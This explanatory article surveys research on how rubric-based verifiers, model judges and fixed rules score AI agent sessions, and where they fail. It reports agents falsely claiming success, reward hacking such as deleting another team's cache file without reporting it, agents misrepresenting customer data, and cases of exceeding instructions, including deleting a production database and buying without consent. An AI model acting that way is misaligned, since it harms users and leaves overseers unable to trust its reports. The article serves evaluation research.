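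The outcome verdict depends on whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. Rosset and colleagues assume that users care about their main intention and would forgive small things, such as an agent rounding $5.95 to $6, but not an unrequested warranty or an invented fact. An agent that does everything right but is stopped by a login wall can earn full process marks and still fail on outcome, because the user's task is not done. Scoring process and outcome separately lets a developer decide whether to count that effort without changing the verdict on whether the session succeeded.

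### Three faults in model-written rubrics

Rosset and colleagues credit better rubrics with about half of their improvement in agreement with people, though they call the evidence anecdotal. Three of the faults they found would affect any rubric written by a model.

The first is the *phantom criterion*, a requirement the task never stated. A user wanted to find a live music event in Nashville on Eventbrite and then songs by its performers on Spotify. An early rubric also required ticket information, a link to the event and links to the songs. The agent scored 5 out of 9 and failed. The fix was to tell the model to include only what the task requires and not to give marks for information the user didn't request. Under the new rubric, the agent scored 5 out of 6 and passed.

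A rubric can also penalise one mistake several times. In one task, an agent had to list the members of two bands, find the one with the longest surname and report his net worth. It chose Timberlake, although Kirkpatrick is longer. If the last criterion requires Kirkpatrick's net worth, the agent loses points for the wrong name and again for the net worth, even if it looked up Timberlake's correctly. To avoid this, the judge scores each step according to the information the agent had at that point, so the agent loses points only for choosing the wrong name.

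This makes the process score more useful for finding the error, but it also raises the score of a session that gave the user the wrong person's net worth. Without a separate outcome verdict, the remedy would bring back the problem of the 0.70 session.

The third fault appeared when a single model call wrote the rubric and scored the session. The model tended to choose criteria that the agent had already satisfied. An agent that found a hotel but never booked it might be scored only on the search. The remedy is to write the rubric before the model sees the transcript. But nobody can predict every obstacle or side effect from the request alone, so the Universal Verifier uses conditional criteria and a search for side effects to adjust the rubric in limited ways after the session.

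### What CUAVerifierBench measured

To test the verifier, Rosset and colleagues assembled CUAVerifierBench, a set of 246 sessions from one small agent, Fara-7B, with human labels for both process and outcome. In-house experts labelled 140 sessions. Annotators working through Browserbase, a company that also has an author on the paper, labelled the other 106, with at least two people per session.

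The two existing judges used for comparison do not use a rubric. WebVoyager's judge receives the screenshots and the agent's final answer but not the full list of actions. WebJudge receives the actions and a selection of screenshots but not the final answer. In the table, the *false-pass rate* is the share of sessions that really failed but were judged successful, and the *false-fail rate* is the share of sessions that really succeeded but were judged failures.

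| Judge | False-pass rate, 140 sessions | False-pass rate, 106 sessions | False-fail rate, 140 sessions | False-fail rate, 106 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager (GPT-4o) | 45% | 60% | 24% | 12% |
| WebJudge (o4-mini) | 22% | 40% | 33% | 12% |
| Universal Verifier (GPT-5.2) | 1% | 8% | 32% | 31% |

The Universal Verifier almost never passed a failed session in the first set, but it rejected nearly a third of the successful ones in both sets. This strictness is useful when a false pass would have serious consequences, but it makes the verifier less suitable for estimating how often an agent succeeds. When Rosset and colleagues used it to re-score Fara-7B's sessions on the WebVoyager benchmark, the measured success rate fell from 74.6% to 37.9%. Both judges make errors, so the true rate is probably between the two.

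Even the low false-pass rates need careful interpretation. The percentages imply that about 59 of the 140 sessions failed, and a judge that made no errors on those 59 could still wrongly pass up to about 5% of failed sessions in general. The published figures also imply that only about 18 of the 106 sessions succeeded, so passing 8% of the failed sessions was enough to make roughly four in ten of the verifier's passes wrong. The designers measured their progress on the 140 sessions, so the 106 sessions are the better guide to how the verifier would perform on new ones.

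### Does it agree with people as well as people agree with each other?

Rosset and colleagues say that the verifier agrees with human annotators about as well as they agree with each other. On the 106 sessions, kappa was 0.58 between the verifier and the human outcome labels, and 0.53 to 0.57 between two annotators. But the annotators had seen the verifier's verdict and reasons before giving their final labels.

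The annotators had first judged each session without seeing the verifier's reasoning, and the verifier does worse against those labels. Its kappa with the labels was 0.39, compared with 0.57 between annotators, and it rejected 62% of the sessions the annotators considered successful. After seeing the verifier's reasoning, annotators changed about one outcome judgement in six. Of the 34 changes, 31 were from success to failure. In the analysis comparing the two stages, kappa rose to 0.63.

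Some of these changes were clearly corrections. One annotator had accepted an agent's pick for the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 because the agent had set the right filters, but noticed a cheaper one in the results after reading the verifier's explanation. In another session, the agent had found a list of maps but never gave it to the user. Other changes may have been deference to a confident explanation. Showing annotators some deliberately wrong verdicts could help distinguish corrections from deference. Without such a test, the 0.58 is probably too high and the 0.39 too low.

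The claim is better supported for the process score. When a score of at least 0.8 counts as success, the verifier's kappa with the first set of labels was 0.43, while the annotators' agreement with each other was 0.36 or 0.45, depending on how they recorded their judgement. People find it harder to agree on whether an agent worked well than on whether it succeeded.

### How much comes from the design and how much from the model?

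The three judges ran on different models, so the main comparison can't show whether the rubric made the difference. Rosset and colleagues also reran the two older judges with GPT-5.2 and report results for the Universal Verifier on weaker models, which allows comparisons on the same model. All the figures are for outcome verdicts on the 140 sessions.

| Model | Judge | False-pass rate | False-fail rate | Kappa |
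|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | WebVoyager | 45% | 24% | 0.31 |
| GPT-4o | Universal Verifier | 36% | 12% | 0.53 |
| o4-mini | WebJudge | 22% | 33% | 0.44 |
| o4-mini | Universal Verifier | 15% | 25% | 0.59 |
| GPT-5.2 | WebVoyager | 10% | 44% | 0.43 |
| GPT-5.2 | WebJudge | 7% | 57% | 0.33 |
| GPT-5.2 | Universal Verifier | 1% | 32% | 0.64 |

On every model, the Universal Verifier makes fewer errors of both kinds than the older judge, and its kappa is at least 0.15 higher. This supports Rosset and colleagues' view that the design matters. The design includes the rubric, the selection of screenshots and the separate outcome verdict, so the table can't show how much each part contributes.

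The Universal Verifier's near-zero false-pass rate depends mostly on the model it uses. Switching WebVoyager's judge from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 reduces its false-pass rate from 45% to 10%, which closes 35 of the 44 points between it and the Universal Verifier. On GPT-4o, the Universal Verifier still passes more than a third of failed sessions, and giving GPT-4o a rubric written by GPT-5.2 only lowers the rate to 34%. A team that used the method with a cheaper model would get better agreement with people, but shouldn't expect a near-zero false-pass rate.

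### Could an AI agent have built it?

The verifier contains about 3,000 lines of code and 2,000 lines of prompts. An expert developed it over three weeks and 32 experiments, raising kappa on the 140 sessions from near zero to about 0.7. Rosset and colleagues then gave the job to Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6. The agent could change the verifier, run it on the same sessions and keep any change that raised kappa without raising the false-pass rate. A second agent checked that the first wasn't copying test examples into the prompts.

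In one version of the test, Rosset and colleagues deleted all the prompts but left the code that organised the evaluation. The agent reached a kappa of about 0.55 in roughly a day. They describe this as 70% of the expert's quality in 5% of the time, although 0.55 is nearer 80% of the expert's 0.7. The agent started with that code and with instructions that included the main design principles, which had taken the expert weeks to work out.

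The agent mostly adjusted thresholds and added wording to address individual errors. The expert had drawn more general lessons from the transcripts. After seeing the verifier fail sessions for trivial reasons, such as an agent not distinguishing an apartment from a rental unit, the expert added a rule separating minor faults from critical ones. Such changes produced the largest improvements.

In the other version, the agent started from the expert's finished verifier and improved on its best result. The agent's most effective change was to the code, which now passed the rubric score to the model that gives the outcome verdict. If the score was at least 95%, that model had to name a specific critical problem before it could fail the session. But the size of the gain is uncertain, because kappa varied from 0.64 to 0.71 between runs with identical prompts. When the agent reran its improved version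 unchanged, kappa fell to 0.64, and the agent concluded that the earlier result had been partly luck.

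## How often do model judges agree with experts, and what misleads them?

An expert spent three weeks tuning the Universal Verifier, but most model judges are much simpler. In *AGENTREWARDBENCH*, Lù and colleagues tested twelve of them, along with the benchmarks' fixed rules.

### Rules and judges against the same experts

Four agents, running on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5-VL, attempted 351 tasks from five web benchmarks and produced 1,302 sessions. Of these benchmarks, WebArena and VisualWebArena use copies of websites, AssistantBench uses the live web, and WorkArena and WorkArena++ use a business platform from ServiceNow. Six researchers who work on web agents reviewed the screenshots, actions and recorded reasoning, and noted whether each agent had reached its goal, risked unwanted side effects or got stuck repeating itself. A second annotator labelled the GPT-4o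 agent's WebArena sessions, and the two annotators agreed about success in 89.3% of them.

Three of the judges came from earlier research. The other nine used a simpler design, in which one model call answers the annotators' three questions. The input is the agent's actions and reasoning, plus the final page as either a screenshot or an accessibility tree (a text outline of the page).

| Evaluator | Precision | Recall |
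|---|---|---|
| Official fixed rules | 83.8% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4o with text outline, the most precise judge | 69.8% | 83.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL with text outline, the judge with the highest recall | 64.3% | 89.8% |
| NNetNav, an earlier design and the least precise judge | 52.5% | 82.4% |

Suppose the experts find 100 successful sessions. The rules pass 56 of them, along with about 11 failed sessions, so a developer can usually trust a pass but will miss nearly half of the successes. GPT-4o, used as the judge, passes 83 of the successes, along with about 36 failed sessions. It misses only 17 successes, but about three in ten of its passes are wrong.

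These results vary by benchmark. The rules' precision was 100% on WorkArena and 25% on AssistantBench. Only 33 tasks came from AssistantBench, so the 25% may be based on only a few passes. GPT-4o's precision ranged from 63% on VisualWebArena and WorkArena++ to 95% on WorkArena. Newer models have superseded every judge model in the table, so the percentages don't show how a current judge would perform. The types of mistake are a better guide, because several recur in studies from 2026.

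### Four kinds of mistake

Lù and colleagues examined the GPT-4o judge's errors and described four common types. In the first, the agent misreads the screen and the judge repeats the misreading. One example is the session mentioned earlier, in which an agent opened the wrong product and wrote that it was in the second row and second column.

In the second type, the judge accepts the agent's account of what it did. One user wanted a list filtered by a unique ID. The agent failed several times to apply the filter, then wrote in its reasoning that it had succeeded. The judge's explanation repeated this claim, although the list remained unfiltered.

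Judges also miss details of the instruction. A user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent found the right cereal, put it in the cart and stopped. The judge passed the session and described the cereal as purchased.

In the last type of error, the judge misunderstands an action. An agent had to give the shortest driving time between an animal shelter in Pittsburgh and Schenley Park. It reached a page showing the time, but then used the command for reporting that a task is impossible, so the user received no answer. The judge noted that the time was on the screen and passed the session.

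In the first two types, the agent's own words served as evidence of success. Advani found that judges of τ²-bench sessions gave completion scores 0.27 to 0.36 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, when a session contained confident phrases such as "successfully updated", regardless of what had actually happened. Advani tried five judge models with five prompts, including one that removed the closing message and one that listed points to verify. Each combination was measured by AUROC, the chance that a judge rates a random false claim of completion as more suspicious than a random real success, which is 0.5 for guessing. No combination exceeded 0.65, even when the prompt included the full task specification.

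A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen. The comparison favours the classifier, because it had learned from labelled sessions and the judges had not. The test was also hard for the judges, because the agent had claimed success in every failed session.

*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* found a different result for coding agents. Judges assessed the same code patches with and without the agent's final message, and the message did not make them accept more faulty patches. This is likely because the patch is the finished work and the judge can inspect it directly, whereas in a customer-service transcript the closing message may be the most prominent sign of what happened.

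### More evidence did not always help

If judges rely too much on the agent's account, showing them more of the environment should help. Lù and colleagues tested this with a GPT-4o mini judge that always saw the agent's actions and reasoning.

| Final page shown as | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot only | 64.5% | 78.3% |
| Text outline only | 61.5% | 86.1% |
| Both | 62.1% | 81.7% |
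| Neither | 60.7% | 73.9% |

The judge with both views was less precise than the judge with only the screenshot, and Lù and colleagues conclude that the additional information distracted it. A difference of 2.4 points in one small model is weak evidence for that. In the last row, where the judge had no view of the page, precision fell by less than four points, which suggests that this judge was mostly using the agent's actions and reasoning even when it could see the page.

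*AgentHorizon* (2026), which tests judges on long computer-use tasks, found that letting a judge go back to any screenshot or action was not enough to make it more accurate. In one control experiment, Qwen 3.6 27B received complete sessions without the user's instruction and still classified 98.9% of them as successful. A session can look finished regardless of what the user asked for, so a judge has to compare it with the request.

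Evidence helps when the judge is also told to check it. For *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated support desk where a script handles every request correctly, then planted one fault in each of 300 sessions and left 100 others without faults. In 200 of the faulty sessions, the final reply was identical to the correct one. For example, the agent issued a refund without first checking whether the customer was eligible.

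When Qwen2.5 14B, a small judge model, was given only the request and the reply, it could not distinguish sessions with hidden faults from clean ones. It flagged 34% to 76% of the hidden faults, depending on the type, but flagged the matching clean sessions equally often. When it was given the whole transcript and told to check each step, it flagged all 200 hidden faults and none of the 100 clean sessions. It did less well when it was given the whole transcript but asked only about the reply, so both the evidence and the instruction mattered.

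The step-checking judge missed most of the false promises planted in agents' replies. Mohammadi had added an invented promise to an otherwise correct message in 50 sessions, and the judge caught 9 of them. A developer therefore has to ask explicitly for checks of both the steps and the reply. Planted faults are also more clear-cut than real agents' mistakes, so the perfect score on hidden faults probably won't carry over to ordinary sessions.

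### How reliable are the experts?

Precision and recall measure agreement with the experts' labels, which also contain mistakes. In an appendix to their paper on the Universal Verifier, Rosset and colleagues re-examined 30 AgentRewardBench sessions that the original annotators had marked as successful, and considered 8 to be failures. In one, the agent had to open the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but it opened a mattress listing with a phone screenshot.

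Rosset and colleagues call this a false-positive rate of 0.27. It is the share of labelled successes that looked wrong (8 of 30), so it isn't comparable with the false-pass rates they report for judges. With only 30 sessions, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 14% to 44%. A single annotator did the re-check, choosing from the best-looking sessions that had ended within their step limit and using the team's own definition of success. Some of the eight may therefore be differences of opinion about what the user would accept. Nobody re-checked the labelled failures.

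Even so, errors of this size would change how the judges' results should be read. Suppose 8 in 30 of all the labelled successes were really failures and the other labels were right. A perfect judge would reject those sessions, so its recall against the published labels would be only 73%, ten points below GPT-4o's. A lenient judge would get credit for accepting the same failed sessions that the experts did.

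People and models also tend to make the same kind of mistake. An annotator who labelled sessions for Rosset and colleagues described a task in which the agent listed the services available at each UPS drop-off point. The annotator accepted the list because the services sounded normal for UPS, but a second look showed that none of them appeared in the screenshots. When a person and a judge both accept a plausible answer without checking it, their agreement makes the judge look accurate even if the answer is wrong.

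How hard a session is to judge depends on the question. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), Im and a colleague independently labelled 120 τ²-bench sessions using the policy, the transcript and the database changes. Kappa was 0.69 on whether the agent had handled the request correctly and 0.48 on whether it had been right to change or not change the records. They agreed on policy compliance in only 65% of sessions. After they settled the criterion together and labelled that question again, agreement rose to 74%, but kappa was still only 0.31. When people disagree this much about policy compliance, a judge's agreement with a human label on it means little.

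A team can reduce the problem by having two people label each session separately, keeping their original answers and reporting how often they agreed. It can also recheck sessions where the judge and the label differ, although this won't find mistakes common to both.

### A judge that passed almost everything

Im's 120 sessions came from a larger set of 2,160, in which agents using GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini handled airline and retail requests. A GPT-4.1 mini judge read each transcript without the policy or a reference answer, much as a company might review real conversations. It agreed with the benchmark's scoring on only 56.2% of sessions. The judge passed 929 of the 1,007 sessions that the benchmark failed, and failed only 17 that the benchmark passed.

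Wrong reference answers could explain some of this, so the human labels matter. The table shows agreement on whether the agent handled the request correctly, with the 120 sessions weighted to represent all 2,160. It gives errors as a share of all sessions.

| Evaluator | Agreement with people | Wrongly passed | Wrongly failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's own scoring | 81.8% | 7.0% | 11.2% |
| Judge | 58.4% | 39.9% | 1.8% |
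| Judge with the policy document | 62.2% | 37.8% | 0.0% |
| Check of whether a change was expected and whether one occurred | 76.6% | 21.6% | 1.9% |
| Passing every session | 56.8% | 43.2% | 0.0% |

The judge was less than two points better than a line of code that passes every session. About 43% of the sessions had failed, and the judge passed roughly nine in ten of those. Giving the judge the policy document helped only slightly. An input length limit truncated 57 of the 120 transcripts, but judging the full versions changed agreement by at most two points.

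GPT-4.1 mini is a small and fairly old model, so Im also tried stronger judges on the labelled sessions. In 11 of these sessions, the agent made a database change it should not have made, such as cancelling a reservation against the policy. GPT-4.1 mini had passed all 11, and the strongest judge still passed 6. When given the policy document, the strongest judge caught all 11 but also failed most of the correct sessions.

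### Why other studies report over 90% agreement

Several benchmarks from 2026 report much better results for their judges. *iPrefBench* tests phone agents on tasks that depend on a user's preferences, *SkillForgeBench* checks whether agents follow written specifications, and *HealthAdminBench* covers administrative work in healthcare.

| Study | What people checked | Agreement with the judge | Kappa |
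|---|---|---|---|
| *iPrefBench* | Success in 100 sessions | 97.0% | 0.94 |
| *SkillForgeBench* | 941 rubric decisions on 50 tasks | 96% | 0.90–0.91 |
| *HealthAdminBench* | 60 subtasks | 93.3% | 0.87 |
| *ToolTurns* | Whether the agent resolved a request | not given | 0.68 |

The 0.87 is calculated from the published figures. *HealthAdminBench* sampled 30 subtasks that the judge had passed and 30 it had failed, so chance agreement is exactly 50%. Its human reviewers, who had not seen the judge's verdicts, also agreed with one another 93.3% of the time.

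The judges in the first three rows received explicit criteria for each task, while Im's judge had to work out from the conversation what success required. This is probably the main reason for the gap. A persuasive closing message is less likely to mislead a judge checking that "the form contains the correct date" than one asked "did the agent succeed?" Explicit criteria are not always enough, though, as Advani's judges did poorly even with the full specification. Agreement also depends on which sessions are sampled, and is high when many failures are obvious and low when the sample is made up of convincing false claims.

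Each of these checks also comes from the team whose benchmark depends on the judge. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) compared six judging methods on five models and found that none was consistently best, so a developer has reason to hesitate before applying a published kappa to other tasks.

The remaining disagreements are often about evidence. *EVIDENT* (2026) had people check judges' verdicts on 126 sessions with agents that operate graphical interfaces. People and judges rarely disagreed about whether the agent had completed the task, but they disagreed more often about whether it had seen the necessary evidence and based its claims on it. In *ToolTurns*, some errors occur because the judge sees only the tool results for the current request. When an agent reuses a fact it looked up earlier, the judge may treat the fact as invented.

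### Repeatable verdicts and long sessions

A judge can be consistent and still be wrong. When Im's judge assessed the same session twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it passed most of the failed sessions.

Once a judge is accurate, variation between its runs matters more. In *SkillForgeBench*, two runs of the same judge differed on 3.3% of decisions, while the judge and the human differed on 3.4% to 3.6%. Because these rates were so close, better prompts had little room to improve measured agreement.

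Mohammadi found no measurable benefit from voting, a common remedy for variation between verdicts. A majority vote of three verdicts caught 84% of all planted faults, compared with 86% for a single verdict, and raised one false alarm in 100 clean sessions, where the single verdict raised none. The three verdicts came from the same model, which mostly missed the same faults each time.

Evaluators also become less accurate when the input is very long. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Agents via Planning*, gave evaluators 1,171 pairs of tool-using sessions and asked which session in each pair was better. The best evaluator averaged 70%, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was fairly stable for inputs below 4,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and fell sharply above 32,000, where several evaluators did worse than guessing. Model judges had to read both sessions at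 once, which doubles the length. No single session reached 30,000 tokens, so the longest inputs must be pairs of unusually long sessions. There can't be many of these pairs, so the size of the decline is less certain than the decline itself.

Wang and colleagues found that when a user changed the request partway through, weaker judges often preferred the agent that had completed the original plan. These judges also tended to prefer unnecessary tool calls to a direct answer, and to credit an agent for retrying after an error even if it had only repeated the failed call. Judges that did well in one area didn't necessarily do well in another. GPT-5 was the best evaluator of safety refusals, at 85%, but scored 46% on difficult multi-turn planning.

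### Do judges prefer their own family?

Developers often worry that a judge will favour text from its own model or from others by the same company. Dennis, Diamond and colleagues (2026) checked whether this could have affected their results in *In-Context Prompting Obsoletes Agent Orchestration for Procedural Tasks*. They ran a customer-service agent on Claude Sonnet in two ways, either with the whole procedure in its prompt or with a program called LangGraph giving it one step at a time. A Claude judge scored 1,200 simulated conversations about travel, technical support and insurance on five qualities, and the agent with the whole procedure in its prompt scored higher in all 15 comparisons.

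GPT-4.1 then scored the same conversations with the same rubric. Eleven of the 15 differences remained statistically significant, including all those for task success, accuracy and consistency. But the first method's advantage in naturalness largely disappeared. Claude had given that method a perfect 5.00 in every domain and the second between 4.58 and 4.84, while GPT-4.1 gave both about 4.0.

This is consistent with a preference for freely written Claude text, as Dennis and colleagues suggest, but doesn't prove one. Claude wrote the agent's messages under both methods, so the experiment couldn't compare Claude's text with text from another company's model. The two judges may also use the top of the scale differently. A second judge from another company is most useful for matters of style, where the first judge's conclusion was least stable.

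A judge doesn't necessarily give a high score to an agent that runs on the same model. In *ToolTurns*, GPT-OSS-120B was both the judge and one of nine agents, and it came last on task success with 55.2%. It often failed to use the required command for finishing a request, so this result can't rule out a smaller bias in its favour.

In *WorldBench* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, three judge models agreed on 94.1% of the items they scored. On 400 items with two human annotations each, all three were slightly more lenient than people but ranked the agents in the same order. Choosing a judge from another model family would not have removed the leniency, because all the judges shared it.

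A judge's errors can also depend on how capable the agent is. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* tested eight configurations of a coding agent and found that judges accepted a larger share of the failed patches from more capable configurations. The rank correlation between capability and false acceptance averaged 0.94. This may be because a stronger agent's failures look more like successes. If so, judging may get harder as agents improve.

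### When an agent learns to satisfy the judge

These weaknesses matter more when a team uses the judge's verdicts to train an agent or to pick the highest-scoring of many versions, because both processes favour whatever the judge rewards. If confident messages and extra tool calls earn passes, the agent can get better at producing them without becoming more useful to customers. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* cites earlier research in which training against a fixed scoring model eventually made the true results worse while the scores kept rising. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, agents trained with more accurate judges ranked higher.

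The main defence is to treat the agent's statements as claims and check them against the end state. Im's simplest check uses no model. It compares whether the task called for a database change with whether one took place, so an agent can't get past it by writing a more convincing message. The check flagged all 11 forbidden changes, but this follows from the definition, because Im counted only unexpected changes as forbidden. It also ignores what the change was, which is why it wrongly passed 21.6% of sessions, compared with 7.0% for the benchmark's own scoring.

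A model's reconstruction of the records protects less well than the records themselves. Chuang and colleagues had people check 50 updates by the state tracker in their simulated payment system, and 92% were correct.

The evaluator also has to know which records the agent wrote itself. AppWorld agents finish by saving a status of "success" or "fail" in a database. Advani examined 1,879 failed sessions with a saved status, and in 1,425 of them the agent had saved "success". The status is part of the end state, but it is the agent's own claim, so the evaluator needs to check for the payment, message or order that the task was supposed to produce.

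## Should the evaluator judge the path as well as the result?

A correct refund in the database shows that the agent issued it, but not whether the agent first checked who was asking for it. An evaluator has to examine the agent's path to find that out. Judging the path is difficult because agents often reach a good result in ways nobody planned.

### Matching tool calls against a list

The most direct way to judge the path is to list the tool calls expected in a correct session and compare the agent's calls with the list. Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) has three versions of this fixed rule. According to ADK's *Evaluation Criteria*, `EXACT` requires all and only the expected calls, in the expected order. `IN_ORDER` requires the same order but allows other calls in between. `ANY_ORDER` requires all the expected calls in any order and also allows others.

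Suppose a customer wants a refund for a broken kettle, and the test's author expects the calls `verify_identity`, `get_order` and `issue_refund`. The shop's policy requires only that the agent verify the customer's identity before issuing the refund and pay the customer once. One agent makes the three calls in order but also looks up the refund policy before paying. Exact matching fails this session because of the extra lookup, while the other two rules pass it. The table shows four more routes to a refund.

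| The agent's calls | Acceptable? | `EXACT` | `IN_ORDER` | `ANY_ORDER` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity, order, policy lookup, refund | Yes | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Order, identity, refund | Yes | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Identity, list of recent orders, refund | Yes | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Refund, identity, order | No | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Identity, order, refund, second refund | No | Fail | Pass | Pass |

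`EXACT` rejects both bad routes but also all three good ones. `ANY_ORDER` accepts two of the good routes but also passes the agent that paid before checking identity and the one that paid twice. Exact and substring matching of words have the same trade-off.

ADK scores each user turn as 1 or 0 and averages the results, so a developer who wants every turn to match has to set the pass mark at 1.0. The rule doesn't support simulated users, presumably because a fixed list of calls only works with fixed user messages. ADK recommends it for regression tests, which check that an update hasn't changed established behaviour, and for workflows that require particular calls in a particular order.

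For most other purposes, Anthropic considers a required sequence too rigid. Agents regularly find valid approaches that the test's author didn't anticipate, like the agent in the third row, which found the order through a different tool. So Anthropic advises developers to grade what the agent produced rather than the path it took.

### What a correct end state can hide

τ-bench can pass a return that the customer never confirmed, and Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a full reward may be necessary for success but not sufficient. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, measured how often passing sessions contain faults that the benchmark doesn't penalise. They ran three agents four times on each airline and retail task. GPT-5 then judged every transcript, with access to the policy and the reference answer, on six points:

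- whether the agent's actions complied with the policy
- whether it described the policy accurately
- whether its claims about its own actions matched its tool calls
- whether it reported data from the tools correctly
- whether it respected the user's stated wishes
- whether it answered the user's questions

Cao and colleagues call a passing session with any of these faults a *corrupt success*.

| Agent | Retail: passed | Retail: passed without a fault | Airline: passed | Airline: passed without a fault |
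|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Depending on the agent, between 27% and 78% of successes were corrupt, meaning that the agent reached the required result but committed faults along the way. When these faults are counted, Mistral drops from above Kimi to below it on the retail tasks. GPT-5's pass^4 on those tasks, its chance of succeeding in all four attempts, falls from 58% to 24%.

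The share of successes that agents reached by breaking policy is much smaller than these figures. In a manual review of the airline sessions, Cao and colleagues found policy breaches in 13 of GPT-5's corrupt successes, 14 of Kimi's and 23 of Mistral's, or about 11%, 15% and 29% of all the airline sessions each agent passed. Even these counts include needless transfers to a human and offers of compensation that the agent never paid. In a few sessions, the agent made a forbidden change and still passed. If the final database matched the reference, the reference presumably contained the same change, so the fault was in the reference answer.

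Many of the other faults concern what the agent told the user, which is part of the result. Kimi moved a customer to the right flight but said it left at 5 p.m., although the tool had returned 11 p.m. The database was correct, but the customer would have reached the airport six hours early. A goal judge that compared the agent's messages with the tool results could catch this without considering the path.

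In another session, a customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member and demanded compensation for a delay. GPT-5 looked up her profile, which listed her as a regular member, but transferred her to a human colleague with a note describing her as Gold. The session passed because GPT-5 had looked up the profile and left the database unchanged. After the evaluation ended, the colleague might have paid her compensation she wasn't entitled to.

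The manual review confirmed that 124 of the 131 airline sessions the judge had flagged were corrupt, or 95%. Cao and colleagues didn't report a similar review of the passing sessions it hadn't flagged, so the number of faults the judge missed is unknown. The flagged sessions are separate from the false claims of completion that Advani counted, because all of Advani's sessions had failed the benchmark's check.

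### Which rules should count?

The measured share of corrupt successes also depends on which rules the evaluator enforces. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) describes AgentPex, a tool that extracts explicit rules from an agent's instructions and has a model check the transcript against them. Of 58 sessions in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned a full reward on τ²-bench, 48 (83%) contained at least one breach of procedure.

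Most of the breaches were minor. In 449 of the 723 found across all the Claude sessions, the agent had sent a message and a tool call in the same turn. In one session, the agent correctly cancelled two duplicate bookings, but AgentPex penalised it for remarking that the customer's itinerary "now makes more sense", because the instructions prohibit subjective comments. It also penalised the agent for not looking up the bookings again afterwards, a step in a plan that AgentPex had predicted. A predicted plan can therefore have the same problem as a fixed list of calls.

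AgentPex also found seven instances in which another model, o4-mini, changed an account without verifying the customer's identity. A company would probably want to block a release over that, but not over a friendly remark. Sharma and colleagues suggest that developers separate mandatory rules from advisory ones when they write the agent's instructions. Without that distinction, it is hard to tell from an 83% breach rate how dangerous an agent is. The check is cheap, at about nine model calls and roughly 2 cents per session.

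### Side effects and cheating

Some of the worst faults are changes nobody requested. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) mentions two from real use. Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation. Comparing the whole database would catch the deletion, if the evaluator had access to it. The purchase is harder to catch from the end state, because an order placed with the user's consent could leave the same record.

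An agent can also reach the required result by cheating, which researchers call *reward hacking*. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared build cache, a store of files that programmers reuse. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. A fixed rule that measured only free space would have passed the session.

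Across 25 scenarios, Gray Swan found cheating in an average of 0.8% of runs by GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% by Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% by Gemini 4 Hydrogen. The highest rate Faisal reports is 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash. With differences this large, a benchmark that checks only outcomes could rank a model that cheats above one that doesn't. But the scenarios were designed to reveal cheating, so these rates don't show what share of passes on another benchmark are dishonest.

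*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), an audit of a cybersecurity benchmark, found that the average pass rate fell from 41.5% to 26.1% when cheated passes no longer counted. Cheating can be as simple as looking up the answer. NIST, the US standards institute, points out that the bugs in SWE-bench Verified are already fixed in newer versions of the software, so an agent with access to those versions can copy the repair. The copied code is correct and passes the tests, so only the transcript shows where it came from.

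Code can sometimes catch a cheating agent without a model reading the transcript. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts in command-line tasks so that code can detect when an agent uses one. Detection is reliable for the planted shortcuts, but an agent may also find others.

### The Opus 4.5 loophole

In one τ²-bench task, a customer wants to move a basic-economy booking by two days. The airline doesn't allow changes to basic-economy flights, so the benchmark's expected outcome is a refusal. Claude Opus 4.5 noticed that the policy also allows a cabin change on any reservation if the flights stay the same. It worked out that the customer could pay to upgrade to economy and then change the flights, which economy bookings allow. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* describes this as a legitimate solution that the benchmark marked as a failure.

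Evaluators would disagree about the session if the agent carried out both steps but the task's author expected only lookups and a refusal.

| Evaluator | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Database comparison | Fail | The reference contains no change to the booking |
| `EXACT` matching of tool calls | Fail | The upgrade and the flight change aren't on the list |
| `ANY_ORDER` matching of tool calls | Pass | The agent made the expected lookups, and extra calls are allowed |
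| Rubric with the item "refuses the change" | Fail | The agent didn't refuse |
| Goal judge that knows only the customer's wish | Pass | The customer has the later flight |
| Judge that checks each step against the policy's wording | Pass | The policy allows both steps |
| Judge that checks the result against the policy's purpose | Uncertain | The policy doesn't explain its purpose |

The verdict depends on whether the customer's goal or the airline's counts, and the task doesn't specify which. Examining the path more closely doesn't settle this, because nobody disputes what the agent did. The session met the customer's goal at a price the customer was willing to pay. The airline's goal is less clear. If the airline wants to stop passengers on the cheapest fare from changing their plans, the session failed, but if it wants them to pay more for flexibility, a customer who buys an upgrade is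 doing what the airline wants.

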